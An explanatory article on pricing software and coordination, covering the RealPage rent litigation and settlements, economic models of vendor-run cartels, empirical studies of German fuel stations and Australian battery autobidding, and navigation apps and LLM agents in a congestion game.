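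*Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) describes the landlords' older approach as "heads in beds", which meant keeping buildings full. The landlords allegedly switched to holding rents above market levels even as vacancies rose. A landlord who does this alone loses tenants to cheaper buildings nearby, so two courts found that the alleged conduct would have been irrational without collusion.

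The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. It objected to the sharing of confidential data and to software features that, in its view, aligned competitors' rents. ProPublica reports that prosecutors cited a landlord who told RealPage it had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. The example is weak evidence by itself, because rents might have risen somewhat anyway in a strong market.

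### Why a vendor might leave average rents alone

A shared vendor does not automatically weaken competition. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) models a vendor selling an algorithm that adjusts prices to demand. Two competing firms decide separately whether to buy it. The vendor wants a high fee, but it can charge a firm no more than the firm would lose by refusing.

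For example, suppose Anna and Ben each own a large building, and letting each apartment costs the owner $1,000 a month. Demand is equally likely to be weak or strong. If Anna's rent is $p$ and Ben's is $q$, both in hundreds of dollars a month, Anna lets $10(a - 2p + q)$ apartments, where $a$ is 13 when demand is weak and 19 when it is strong. The same formula applies to Ben with the rents swapped.

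| | Rent when demand is weak | Rent when demand is strong | Average profit per landlord, before any fee | Tenants' average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can forecast demand | $1,200 | $1,200 | $8,000 | $25,000 |
| Each makes their own forecasts and competes | $1,100 | $1,300 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Both buy the vendor's algorithm | $1,050 | $1,350 | $10,250 | $18,250 |

Tenants' surplus is the difference between the most they would have paid and the rent. The average rent is $1,200 in every row, but rents vary more around that average with the vendor's algorithm. If Ben buys the algorithm and Anna refuses, she does best by charging $1,200 and earns $8,000 on average, however much Ben's rent varies around its average. The vendor can therefore make rents vary more, which raises its clients' profits, without making refusal more attractive.

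If the vendor instead raised the average rent by adding $100 to both recommendations, Anna and Ben would earn $11,250 each. But if Anna refused, she could undercut Ben at $1,225 and earn $10,125. The algorithm would then be worth only $1,125 to her instead of $2,250, so the vendor would have to halve its fee.

Harrington finds that when demand varies enough, the software vendor makes prices more sensitive to demand without changing the average price. This harms consumers because prices are higher when demand is strong, which is when they buy most. The harm is greater when the firms' products are more alike, because competition between such firms would otherwise keep prices close to costs, while the vendor's prices still rise and fall with demand.

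In the model, a firm that buys the algorithm cannot change its prices, but a landlord can override a recommendation. When the vendor recommends $1,350, Anna can infer that demand is strong, and if Ben charges $1,350, her most profitable rent is about $1,312. Strictly speaking, obedience therefore fails, but disobeying gains her only $281, or 1.5% of her profit. A busy manager might well accept the recommendation instead of looking for a slightly better rent.

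### A vendor that manages a cartel

If landlords agree to adopt the software together or to follow its recommendations, the vendor can serve as the hub of a cartel. Harrington (2026) argues in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* that the vendor would be unusually good at this role. A cartel has to agree on prices, check that its members charge them and punish those who don't.

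A manufacturer that coordinates retailers usually does so with a suggested retail price, which is hard to adjust when demand changes. A pricing vendor can recommend a different rent for each kind of apartment and revise it daily. It already receives its clients' actual rents, so it would notice almost any departure from its advice. It can also threaten to cut off a client who keeps ignoring that advice, which, unlike the punishments in the laboratory markets, does not require anyone to lower prices.

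This threat works only if the forecasts are valuable, so better software permits a higher markup. Suppose demand in Anna and Ben's market never varied, so that $a$ was always 16. If the vendor recommended $1,300, each would earn $9,000 by following it, but either could earn $10,125 by refusing and undercutting the other, so neither would buy the advice without some further inducement. When demand does vary, each earns $11,250 at the same average rent, because the forecasts let them charge more when demand is high and less when it is low. In this example, free software could raise the average rent to as much as $141 above the competitive level before refusing it became more profitable.

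Better forecasting increases the risk of collusion here, although economists usually count it as a benefit to weigh against that risk. Harrington considers it suspicious when rivals pay for recommendations from a vendor that has nothing useful to offer. But a vendor with excellent forecasts might be providing a legitimate service, running a cartel or doing both.

### Separating forecasts from coordination

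Calder-Wang and Kim tried to distinguish these possibilities using American rents from 2005 to 2019. Their data, from Moody's property-information service, cover 50 metropolitan areas and include 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments in 2019. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used pricing software and when they started. By 2019, about 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments had the software.

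They first compared buildings with and without the software in the same metropolitan area and price range. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer vacancies. During the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Software would raise rents in a boom whether it followed demand or coordinated landlords, so the higher rents don't show which it did. In a recession, coordination would still keep rents up, so the lower rents are strong evidence that the software helped landlords respond to demand.

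Next, they looked at neighbourhoods where more of the buildings used the same software. Its users charged higher rents there and had lower occupancy. Better forecasting alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction as adoption spreads, so this pattern points towards coordination. Hidden differences in costs could also produce it, however, and the researchers did not treat it as proof. (Harrington proposes a related test of whether prices rise with the adoption rate.)

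Their most direct test uses ten cities from 2009 to 2019. It takes three steps:

1. They estimated how tenants choose between apartments, and therefore how many tenants each building would lose, and to whom, if it raised its rent.
2. They calculated the markup each landlord would charge to maximise its own profit, and the markup it would charge to maximise the joint profit of everyone using the same software. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the building's costs.
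3. They checked which estimates behaved more like real costs. A similar new building across the street reduces what a landlord can charge, but it shouldn't change what the landlord spends on running the building. If the estimated costs move with the competition, the assumption behind them is probably wrong.

Joint profit maximisation did better among RealPage's own clients before the 2017 merger, with a test statistic of 2.93, and among LRO's clients, with 2.67. Both values are above 1.96, the threshold for statistical significance. There was no significant evidence of coordination between RealPage's clients and LRO's, even though they operated in the same cities. This absence makes it harder to attribute the results within each group to something all large landlords had in common.

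After the merger, the evidence for full coordination among all of RealPage's clients was not significant either (1.48), which fits with the company having kept the systems separate. The test compares only two explanations, so it can favour coordination over competition even if coordination describes the market poorly.

### How much coordination might have cost tenants

In 2019, the joint markup exceeded the individual markup by an average of $24.90 per apartment per month, up from $13.60 in 2009. The 2019 difference was 1.7% of the average rent of $1,431 in the ten cities. It would be $53.10 if RealPage got all its clients, including those using LRO, to maximise their joint profit. A conference presentation by Calder-Wang and Kim headlines the $53 figure, but it assumes more coordination than their test clearly supports.

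A rough calculation shows why the markup is modest and why it grows with client share. If all buildings were alike, the most profitable margin between rent and cost would be

$$m = \frac{p}{\varepsilon(1-d)},$$

where $p$ is the rent, $\varepsilon$ is the percentage of tenants a building loses by raising its rent 1%, and $d$ is the fraction of those tenants who move to a building whose profit also counts. With a rent of $1,431 and an $\varepsilon$ of 3.26, a landlord who cares only about its own profit ($d = 0$) has a margin of $439. If 5% of departing tenants move to another client of the vendor, joint maximisation adds $23. If 10% do, it adds $49. Most tenants who leave one of the buildings in the data choose a rental outside the data altogether, such as a smaller building, so coordination has limited power over them.

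Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $24.90 a month per apartment comes to about $105 million a month across 4.2 million apartments, or $1.25 billion a year. They give an annual total of $1.5 billion, which doesn't match their monthly figure. They consider their estimate a lower bound because it leaves out landlords without the software, who could also raise rents when their rivals did. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) built on an earlier version of their work and estimated a cost of $70 a month for each apartment priced with the software.

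The software also affects rents by helping landlords respond to demand. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that landlords without it charged markups 49% above the most profitable level from 2009 to 2011, when they were slow to cut rents, and 29% below it from 2016 to 2019, when they were slow to raise them. In Seattle in 2009, responding better to demand lowered users' rents by more than coordination raised them. By 2019, both effects raised rents. A tenant might object equally to both increases, but competition law mainly addresses coordination.

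Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software, and they stress that their results are not forensic evidence of collusion. Joint profit maximisation can also arise without anyone intending it. If many of the software's clients in a neighbourhood raise rents at the same time, few tenants leave any one building, because the alternatives have become more expensive too. Software that learns from this will underestimate how many tenants a landlord would lose by raising rents alone, and it will recommend rents that are too high for a competitive market.

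A follow-up study, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), examines how much of the rise in rents shared information could explain without collusion. It uses Bayes correlated equilibrium, which extends Aumann's obedience condition to players who are uncertain about things like demand. The method identifies which costs could make the observed rents consistent with landlords who respond only to their own interests, whatever information they have. If those costs are implausible, the rents probably required something more, such as a threat of future punishment.

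### The case for the defence

RealPage emphasises that landlords may follow, modify or ignore its recommendations. This freedom matters legally because a landlord who decides each rent for itself may not have agreed to anything. It is less reassuring economically, because advice can coordinate players who are free to refuse it, as it does in Chicken. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) also cite the Justice Department's allegation that recommendations raise market rents even when landlords don't accept them. For instance, a manager who would have charged $1,300 might settle on $1,325 after seeing a recommendation of $1,350.

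The defence has a better argument about data. Plaintiffs in several cases claimed that no firm would give confidential data to a vendor that also served its rivals unless the rivals had agreed to do the same. Harrington thinks this is probably wrong. A landlord can gain from a skilled vendor's analysis of its own records even if no competitor subscribes, and it probably cannot work out a rival's data from the rents the software recommends. Sharing data with a vendor is therefore poor evidence of a conspiracy. The National Apartment Association (2026), a landlord group, and its allies went further, asking the government to recognise that sharing information can help competition and that pricing software can be "highly procompetitive".

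Rents may also just follow demand. A lawyer for RealPage told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies". Calder-Wang and Kim found lower rents and fewer vacancies in the recession, but higher rents and more vacancies in the recovery. The higher rents don't prove collusion, because landlords without the software were probably charging too little to maximise their own profits.

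Another argument is that landlords have little to gain from coordinating. According to an article published by PYMNTS, nearly full buildings barely compete for each other's tenants because they have little room for people who leave a rival. This is plausible, since average occupancy in the ten cities was about 95%, and it may help explain why the estimated markup is under 2% of rent. But the argument concerns only the size of the harm, and a landlord with 10,000 apartments would still earn about $3 million a year from an extra $24.90 a month on each.

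### Fixing prices and exchanging information

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies to agreements. If landlords independently choose the same vendor and its software raises rents, there may be no agreement to prosecute. To prove a hub-and-spoke cartel, plaintiffs have to show that the spokes, here the landlords, agreed with each other, a link that lawyers call the rim. Evidence might include a vendor telling each landlord that its recommendations would exceed competitive rents and that it was telling the others the same. Such an agreement is harder to recognise when the hub is a pricing vendor, because discussing prices with clients is its job.

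American courts normally condemn an agreement between competitors to fix prices without asking whether it had benefits, but they judge an agreement to exchange information under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. According to Harrington, the Justice Department's case concerned an unlawful agreement to share information, so the department did not need to prove that landlords had agreed on rents.

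The renters alleged price fixing, but the federal court in Tennessee that heard their combined cases chose the rule of reason. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* explains that the court saw several "imperfections" in the alleged conspiracy. Landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and had kept some control over their pricing, and nobody enforced the recommendations. A federal court in Seattle took the stricter approach in a similar case against Yardi, another vendor. Harrington's theory suggests that some of the imperfections matter less than they seem to, because landlords have less need to talk to each other or give up control when the vendor sees every rent and can withdraw its service.

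Hotel guests have had less success in court than renters. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, plaintiffs accused Las Vegas hotels of using shared software to raise room prices. The federal court in Nevada dismissed the case in May 2024, reasoning that a vendor can use data from all its customers to improve its product without giving one customer access to another's confidential information. On appeal, the plaintiffs dropped their conspiracy claim and argued only that the software licences restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in August 2025. In the court's view, hotels do not restrain competition just by separately buying the same software if they remain free to set their own prices.

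### The RealPage settlements

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reports. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The main rules limit what its software may use and how it may treat rents:

| Subject | Rule |
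|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | RealPage may not use other owners' nonpublic data, except from another metropolitan area to fill gaps for a building with under two years of records |
| Training its models | Other owners' data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from current leases |
| Other owners' rents | These may train only the model that predicts whether a tenant will renew after a rent offer |
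| Local patterns | Models trained on other owners' data may not learn about areas smaller than a state |
| Occupancy | The software may not reduce a landlord's target number of leases |
| Daily limits on changes | Limits must leave as much room for cuts as for increases |
| Overrides | RealPage may not discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation or reward anyone for getting it accepted |

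RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor, and it may not discuss pricing strategies, or market trends based on nonpublic data, at meetings of its clients. It can still use public data such as advertised rents.

The occupancy rule seems especially well aimed because landlords who coordinate charge more and leave more apartments empty, and the rule directly limits those vacancies by banning cuts to the target number of leases. The limits on data also make it harder for the software to predict how many of a building's tenants would move to another client's building. But they don't fully solve the problem of landlords raising rents at the same time. Even a model based on one building's records will reflect the fact that few tenants leave when rents rise across the neighbourhood. The American Antitrust Institute asked how the settlement would stop RealPage from recommending above-market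 rents, which the data rules don't forbid.

The landlords settled separately. Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, agreed to pay nine states $7 million. A judge approved its settlement with the Justice Department in March 2026, according to Courthouse News. The department proposed settlements with two more companies, Willow Bridge in July and Pinnacle in September.

The renters' lawsuits ended with settlements of nearly $360 million, which the Tennessee court approved in October 2026. That equals three to four months of the markup Calder-Wang and Kim estimate for 2019. Because the parties settled, the court never decided whether the landlords had fixed prices. The District of Columbia's case against RealPage continues, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

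### State and city laws

Some legislators have tried to regulate the software without waiting for courts to decide what counts as an agreement. McQuade (2025) argues that legislation is needed because existing antitrust law does not adequately address schemes like the one alleged against RealPage.

San Francisco and Philadelphia passed the first city bans in 2024, aimed at software that uses competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents. New York State's law, in force since December 2025, is broader and covers software that combines information from several landlords to recommend rents, even if the information is public. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and it also forbids coercing a business into adopting the recommended price. Under the conspiracy rule, plaintiffs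 must still prove an agreement, but the law makes it easier for them to get a case past its opening stage.

Congress came close to blocking such laws. A provision in the 2025 budget bill would have prevented states and cities from restricting AI-based software, including rent-setting tools, and a landlord group lobbied hard for it. The Senate voted on July 1 to remove the provision, according to the Warrington College of Business' *Data Debate*.

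A ban on nonpublic data would not stop the vendor in Harrington's 2022 model, which does not need such data from rivals. The vendor raises its clients' profits by making their prices follow demand more closely, which leaves tenants worse off even though the landlords never coordinate. New York's law might apply to such a vendor if the vendor combined data from several landlords, but the law could also deprive tenants of the lower rents that better forecasts seem to bring in a recession.

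## Shared software at fuel stations and grid batteries

Courts seldom see a written agreement between competitors who share pricing software, so regulators and plaintiffs usually have to infer an agreement from how the firms behave. High prices are weak evidence because costs or demand may explain them, and so is buying the software, because a firm acting alone can profit from it. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) proposes looking at how the users' average price changes as more firms adopt the software.

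### The adoption-rate test

The vendor in Harrington's 2022 model has no reason to raise its clients' average price, because firms decide independently whether to buy its software. If firms instead agree to adopt the software together, the vendor can run them as a cartel. As more firms join, fewer are left to undercut the cartel, and its most profitable price rises.

To see how large the difference could be, take Anna and Ben's rental market, with the same costs and demand, but suppose there are many landlords instead of two. His formulas then give these average rents:

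| Share of landlords using the software | Users, if they adopted independently | Users, if they coordinated | Other landlords, if the users coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1,200 | $1,215 | $1,201 |
| 50% | $1,200 | $1,234 | $1,205 |
| 75% | $1,200 | $1,261 | $1,212 |
| 100% | $1,200 | $1,300 | – |

At any given adoption rate, users' rents rise and fall with demand by the same amount in both cases, and only the average rent differs. Volatile prices therefore aren't evidence of a cartel.

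The table also suggests testing whether non-users' prices rise with adoption and whether users charge more than non-users. Harrington trusts these tests less because non-users may take time to respond to a cartel's prices, and users may have lower costs, which would hide their higher markup.

Differences between firms can also bias the main test. If the firms with the highest costs adopt first, users' average price may fall as adoption spreads, even if the users are colluding. Conversely, a vendor that sells most of its software in expensive towns could appear to be coordinating its customers' prices when it isn't. The test is more reliable when adoption varies for reasons unrelated to prices, such as a shortage of staff to install the software.

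The test also misses a cartel that includes every firm in the market, both users and non-users of the software, because prices are then at the monopoly level at any adoption rate. A vendor that knew about the test could avoid detection by keeping its average price flat, but would give up some profit.

Finally, someone has to know which firms adopted the software. A court can order a vendor to disclose its clients, but American plaintiffs may need evidence of this kind before their case reaches that stage.

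### German fuel stations

Harrington cites a study of German fuel stations, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), as a proof of concept. The researchers found that margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if all the stations adopted pricing software.

German stations must report every price change within a minute, and websites and apps publish the prices. But there was no public record of which stations used the software, which became widely available in 2017. In an earlier version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for sudden changes in how each of 16,027 stations set its prices between 2016 and 2018. They examined how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. If at least two of these changed within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter.

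They found 3,323 adopters, more than half of which changed in the spring or summer of 2017. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from about six changes a day to nine, and those with a break in response time went from responding in 64 minutes to 54. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe a later version of the analysis that used four signs of adoption, including responses to oil prices and the weather, and classified about 20% of stations as adopters.

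Stations that adopted the software tended to be in denser areas with more competition, so simply comparing them with other stations would be misleading. The researchers instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A high share suggests that headquarters was helping stations install the software, which would make adoption more likely for reasons unrelated to the local market.

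In the 2021 version, adoption raised a station's margin by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%. In the later version, the increase was about 15%. Average margins did not change significantly at stations with no rival in their postcode, although better forecasts alone should help those stations too. In postcodes with two stations, the average margin did not change measurably if only one adopted, but it rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, if both did. Drivers then paid about 4 cents a litre more.

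This increase appears in every version, but its size is uncertain. Assad's 2020 working paper put it at 28%, while Clark and Ershov reported almost 40% for markets with two or three stations. A marketing research institute's notice of a 2024 talk by Ershov gave 30% (MSI, 2024). In the 2021 data, both stations adopted the software in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes.

Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A station gains little by undercutting a rival that matches the cut at once, so this behaviour resembles the punishments that kept prices high in some of the laboratory markets.

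Nobody knows whether these stations shared a supplier. Harrington writes that software from a2i Systems, a Danish company, was widely adopted in Germany, and a German trade magazine reported that it was available there. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the country. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software, because the remedy may depend on whether rivals use the same algorithm.

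The German results match Harrington's prediction for coordinated adoption but are weak evidence of such coordination, because his model assumes a common vendor. Two unrelated programs that each learned to match price cuts could produce the same pattern. The year's delay seems to favour the explanation of unrelated programs, since a vendor running a cartel could have raised prices as soon as both stations signed up. Harrington also notes that his test needs at least three firms, because two firms that coordinate either both adopt or both refuse.

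Station owners seem to have used the software as supplied, whichever supplier it came from. One provider reported that 80% to 90% of owners did not customise it or interfere with its default operation.

### How grid batteries bid

Grid batteries provide better evidence because researchers can see their bids and often find out who supplied the software. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) studied 52 large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market from April 2025 to February 2026.

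The market holds an auction every five minutes. In each region, the market operator accepts the cheapest offers that meet demand, and the most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for every seller. Companies that run batteries usually charge them during the day, when solar power is plentiful, and sell the energy in the evening. They can offer each battery's energy at up to ten prices. They must set these prices the day before, but can change the quantity at each price until shortly before the auction.

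A battery can therefore hold energy back by raising its asking price to a level that buyers are unlikely to pay. This is often good management, since energy sold at six o'clock is not available at seven, when it may be worth more. But holding back also raises the current price for every other seller. Among rival batteries, it can be the cooperative move in a dilemma game, with electricity customers paying the higher price.

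Owners choose goals and limits, such as how much risk to take, and autobidding software calculates and submits the bids. Eschenbaum thinks owners rarely override it, because the calculations are complex and there are 288 auctions a day. In practice, owners come close to delegating the bidding to the software. He linked 42 of the batteries to 11 providers, using company filings, public statements and known combinations of hardware and software. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran about two-thirds of the capacity he could link to a provider.

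### Why bids move together

Rival battery operators may submit similar bids because they have the same information. If a shortage is likely this evening, every operator in the region has reason to save energy for it, whatever software they use.

Batteries with the same provider may also use the same bidding method. Two copies of a program will turn the same forecast into similar bids, and may revise them at the same time. Before July 2025, the average correlation in the timing of bid revisions was 0.20 for batteries with the same provider in different regions, but only 0.04 for batteries with different providers in the same region. Local conditions can't explain why batteries in different regions revised their bids together.

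Or the software may give weight to other clients' profits, holding back one client's energy so the others can sell at a higher price. Only this one of the three causes amounts to cooperation between the batteries.

Eschenbaum used a July 2025 disclosure reform to study the effect of information. The market operator began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region held and each battery's level on the previous trading day. Before then, rivals had to estimate these figures. After the reform, the correlation in the timing of revisions rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for batteries with the same provider in the same region.

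The effect on bids was more subtle. The correlation in how high batteries bid stayed at 0.37 for pairs with the same provider and region, but fell from 0.27 to 0.23 for pairs in the same region with different providers. It also fell for pairs in different regions. Bids from the same provider therefore became more alike relative to other bids, mainly because the other bids became less alike.

The reform also seems to have helped batteries use their energy better. In 22% of the cases he sampled from before the reform, Eschenbaum could find a change to the energy bid that would have earned the owner at least $1 more. That share fell to 9% afterwards. A regulator might lose this benefit if it withheld the information in order to make bids less alike.

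Similar bids can harm customers even if the software maximizes only each owner's profit. In Eschenbaum's model, prices follow shortages more closely when fewer providers run the batteries. This harms customers without raising the average price, much as Harrington's independent vendor harms tenants. Bids that move together are therefore not enough to show collusion.

### Testing for weight on other clients' profits

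Eschenbaum's main test looks for profitable sales that a battery did not make. Suppose selling more energy now would earn its owner an extra $g$, after allowing for what that energy would be worth later. The sale would also lower the price and cost other owners' batteries on the same software $\ell$. If the software gives those batteries' profits a weight of $\lambda$, it will hold the energy back when

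$$g - \lambda \ell \le 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \lambda \ge \frac{g}{\ell}.$$

With a weight $\lambda$ of 0, the software counts only the owner's profit, and with a weight of 1 it counts the other clients' profits equally. If a sale would earn the owner $60 and cost the other clients $100, skipping the sale makes sense only if $\lambda$ is at least 0.6.

To find such cases, Eschenbaum took bids from between 4 and 10 p.m. and moved 10%, 25% or 50% of the relevant energy from just above the market price down to it. He then reran the auction with a program that reproduces the operator's calculations, usually giving prices within a few cents per megawatt-hour of the real ones. He did this for about 47,000 changes to energy bids and estimated which weight best explained why the batteries had not made these sales.

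The estimated weight was at least 0.75, and mostly 1, when a provider ran about 30% to 70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. Below 30%, the test showed no sign that the software accounted for other clients. Above 70%, too few separate owners remained for a reliable estimate. A threshold is plausible because holding back helps a provider's other clients more when they have more energy to sell. In Shaki and colleagues' paper, the provider also advised cooperation only once its share of clients was large enough.

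Any battery selling at the time would lose from a lower price, so any group of batteries might have appeared to explain the restraint. To check this, Eschenbaum built 500 placebo groups from batteries in the same region and auction that had different owners and software. He matched them to the real group in number and capacity. None explained the restraint as well as the batteries that shared the software. This also counts against the idea that owners held back because they had other power stations or contracts that gained from high prices.

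The result also doesn't seem to come from judging bids in hindsight, when a sale may look profitable even if it didn't when the software placed the bid. The effect was strongest in bids from the last 15 minutes before an auction, when forecasts are most accurate, and it disappeared in bids placed more than an hour ahead.

Hidden costs, such as battery wear, are harder to rule out. Eschenbaum calculated how large they would have to be to match concern for other clients as an explanation for the restraint. For Tesla's software, the required cost was $16 per megawatt-hour in one range of client share and $59 in another, and no cost was large enough in the other two ranges. For Fluence's, it ranged from $8 to $28. He compared these figures with about $11, the largest change in his estimates of the value of stored energy when he varied the calculation. The case against Fluence's software is therefore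 weaker, especially at client shares of 30% to 40%, where the required cost was only $8.

The test estimates the weight from bids, not the software's code, so it doesn't show that anyone programmed the software to protect other clients. Software that held back because it predicted retaliation from the provider's other batteries might produce the same pattern.

### The cost to electricity customers

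In the cases where Eschenbaum found this behaviour, one battery holding back raised the regional price by a median of A$1.28 and an average of A$2.70 per megawatt-hour. He estimates that this costs consumers about A$5.5 million a year, of which A$3.1 million comes from batteries using Tesla's software and A$2.4 million from those using Fluence's.

These figures come from changing one battery's bid while holding all the others fixed, so they do not predict what prices would be if every battery served only its owner. Eschenbaum considers them conservative because several batteries holding back together could raise prices further, and Australia is building many more batteries. He also left out six days of extreme prices.

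He does not claim that either provider has market power in electricity as a whole, because his client shares cover only batteries, not rivals such as gas and hydro plants. He also does not claim that provider concentration is why bids were more similar in some regions, since those regions may differ in other ways.

Regulators who measure concentration by ownership could still miss the behaviour he found. Queensland and Victoria accounted for 73% of the auctions where he detected it, and battery capacity in both states was more than twice as concentrated by software provider as by owner.

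## Navigation apps and shared roads

A driver who takes a slower route to ease congestion helps everyone on the faster one, including people who don't use her navigation app. Those outsiders may gain more than the drivers who cooperate. By contrast, a battery that holds back energy helps other sellers at the expense of electricity customers.

### Two roads

Suppose many drivers make the same trip every morning and can take either of two roads. The first is long but never congested, so it always takes an hour. The second is short but narrow, and takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the fraction of drivers on it. Since the second road never takes more than an hour, each driver does at least as well by choosing it, whatever the others do. If everyone chooses it, the trip takes them all an hour.

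The average time in hours is $(1-x) + x^2$, which is lowest when half the drivers take each road. Half of them then spend an hour and the others spend 30 minutes, so the average is 45 minutes.

The drivers on the first road gain nothing that day, so everyone benefits only if they take turns or toss a coin each morning. Tossing a coin counts as cooperating, and always taking the second road counts as defecting. A driver who tosses a coin expects to spend $(1+x)/2$ hours, while one who defects spends $x$. Defecting therefore saves her $(1-x)/2$ hours, which is positive unless everyone else is already on the second road. In that case the two roads take equally long and she loses nothing by cooperating, which is the one difference from a standard dilemma game.

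### An app that serves some of the drivers

Now suppose a share $s$ of the drivers use an app that minimises its users' average time, and they do what it tells them. Everyone else takes the second road. If the app sends a fraction $\lambda$ of its users to the second road, the time on that road is $1 - s(1-\lambda)$, and its users average

$$(1-\lambda) + \lambda\big[1 - s(1-\lambda)\big] = 1 - s\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

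The users' average travel time is lowest when $\lambda$ is 1/2, so the app sends half its users to each road, however many users it has. Users then average $1 - s/4$ hours, and non-users spend $1 - s/2$ hours.

| App's share of drivers | Users' average time | Non-users' time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The app and its figures are hypothetical, but the even split agrees with a theorem about competing route planners in *When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025).

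Everyone travels for less than the hour they would spend without the app, but non-users save twice as much time as users. A large provider's clients were at a similar disadvantage in the prisoner's dilemma. When 80% of drivers use the app, the users on the first road spend an hour and could spend about 0.60 hours by ignoring the app. A user who deletes it cuts her average from 0.80 to 0.60 hours. When a share $s$ of drivers use the app, deleting it saves a user $s/4$ hours on average, so the incentive to leave shrinks as others leave. At a share of 20%, the saving is only three minutes a day, and many people might not bother.

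A rival app for the remaining 20% of drivers would not help. According to Geffner and colleagues' theorem, it would send all its users down the second road unless it had more than a third of the drivers. When several apps are the same size, each sends too few drivers down the other road. Two such apps put 2/3 of the traffic on the second road, for an average trip of 0.78 hours, and four put 4/5 there, for an average of 0.84 hours.

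### Apps that find the fastest route

Navigation apps usually look for the fastest route for each user. In the example, such an app keeps sending people to the second road as long as that road takes less than an hour, so everyone ends up spending an hour. Its users have no reason to ignore its advice, but they are no better off than they would be without it.

*Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (2013) proves a more general result about a mediator that resembles a GPS device. Drivers tell it their destinations, and it suggests a route to each driver. In a large enough game, no driver can gain much by lying to it or ignoring its suggestion. The mediator helps drivers settle on one equilibrium when there are several, but the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which travel can be much slower than under the best routing.

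Fastest-route advice can also harm people who aren't driving. In 2017, apps sent so much highway traffic through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. The UC ITS policy brief *Spatio-temporal Road Charge* links such new congestion to the fact that a few companies now give directions to most of the US population. Ride-hailing adds to this, since tens of thousands of drivers in one city may use the same routing app.

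Having several apps may not spread traffic much, because they often recommend similar routes. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* found that the routes different services suggested were 68% to 97% similar. On average, the suggested routes were only 57% similar to the fastest routes calculated by a traffic simulator.

### Identical agents and a shared warning

AI agents that choose routes for people can do worse than selfish drivers, even when there is no dilemma to solve. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) used two identical roads, each taking $20 + 80x$ minutes, where $x$ is the share of drivers on that road. An even split gives everyone 60 minutes, and nobody can gain by switching. The drivers only have to spread out, and if each of 50 drivers chose by tossing a coin, the average trip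 would take 60.8 minutes.

The researchers had 50 agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, choose a road in each of 60 rounds. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, their trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the message and switch to that road. About 96% of the agents stayed on the more crowded road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent that switched alone would have cut its time from 95 minutes to 26. Agents rarely switched, and all ten groups remained crowded onto one road even when the researchers extended the game to 100 rounds.

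In Chicken, a shared adviser helped by giving the two players different but coordinated recommendations. These agents reasoned alike from the same message, so they made the same choice when they needed to make different ones. Giving them different messages helped. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when every agent saw the previous day's travel times, 65 minutes when five of them got the warning instead, and 95 minutes when all 20 got the warning.

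The warning's effect depends on the model. It added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With its reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes after the warning. But with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, traffic crowded onto one road even without the warning, and the average time was 92 minutes.

Twelve groups of 20 people did much better, averaging about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others avoided it, which may have helped keep the roads balanced.

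Ezaki and colleagues also mixed people with GPT-5.4 mini agents and gave everyone the warning. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, although they didn't know how many of the other players were AI. As with the hypothetical app, the drivers without the shared adviser gained most. But here the agents' losses did not lead to a better overall result. The whole group averaged 71 minutes, which is worse than an even split.

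### Giving drivers a reason to take the slow road

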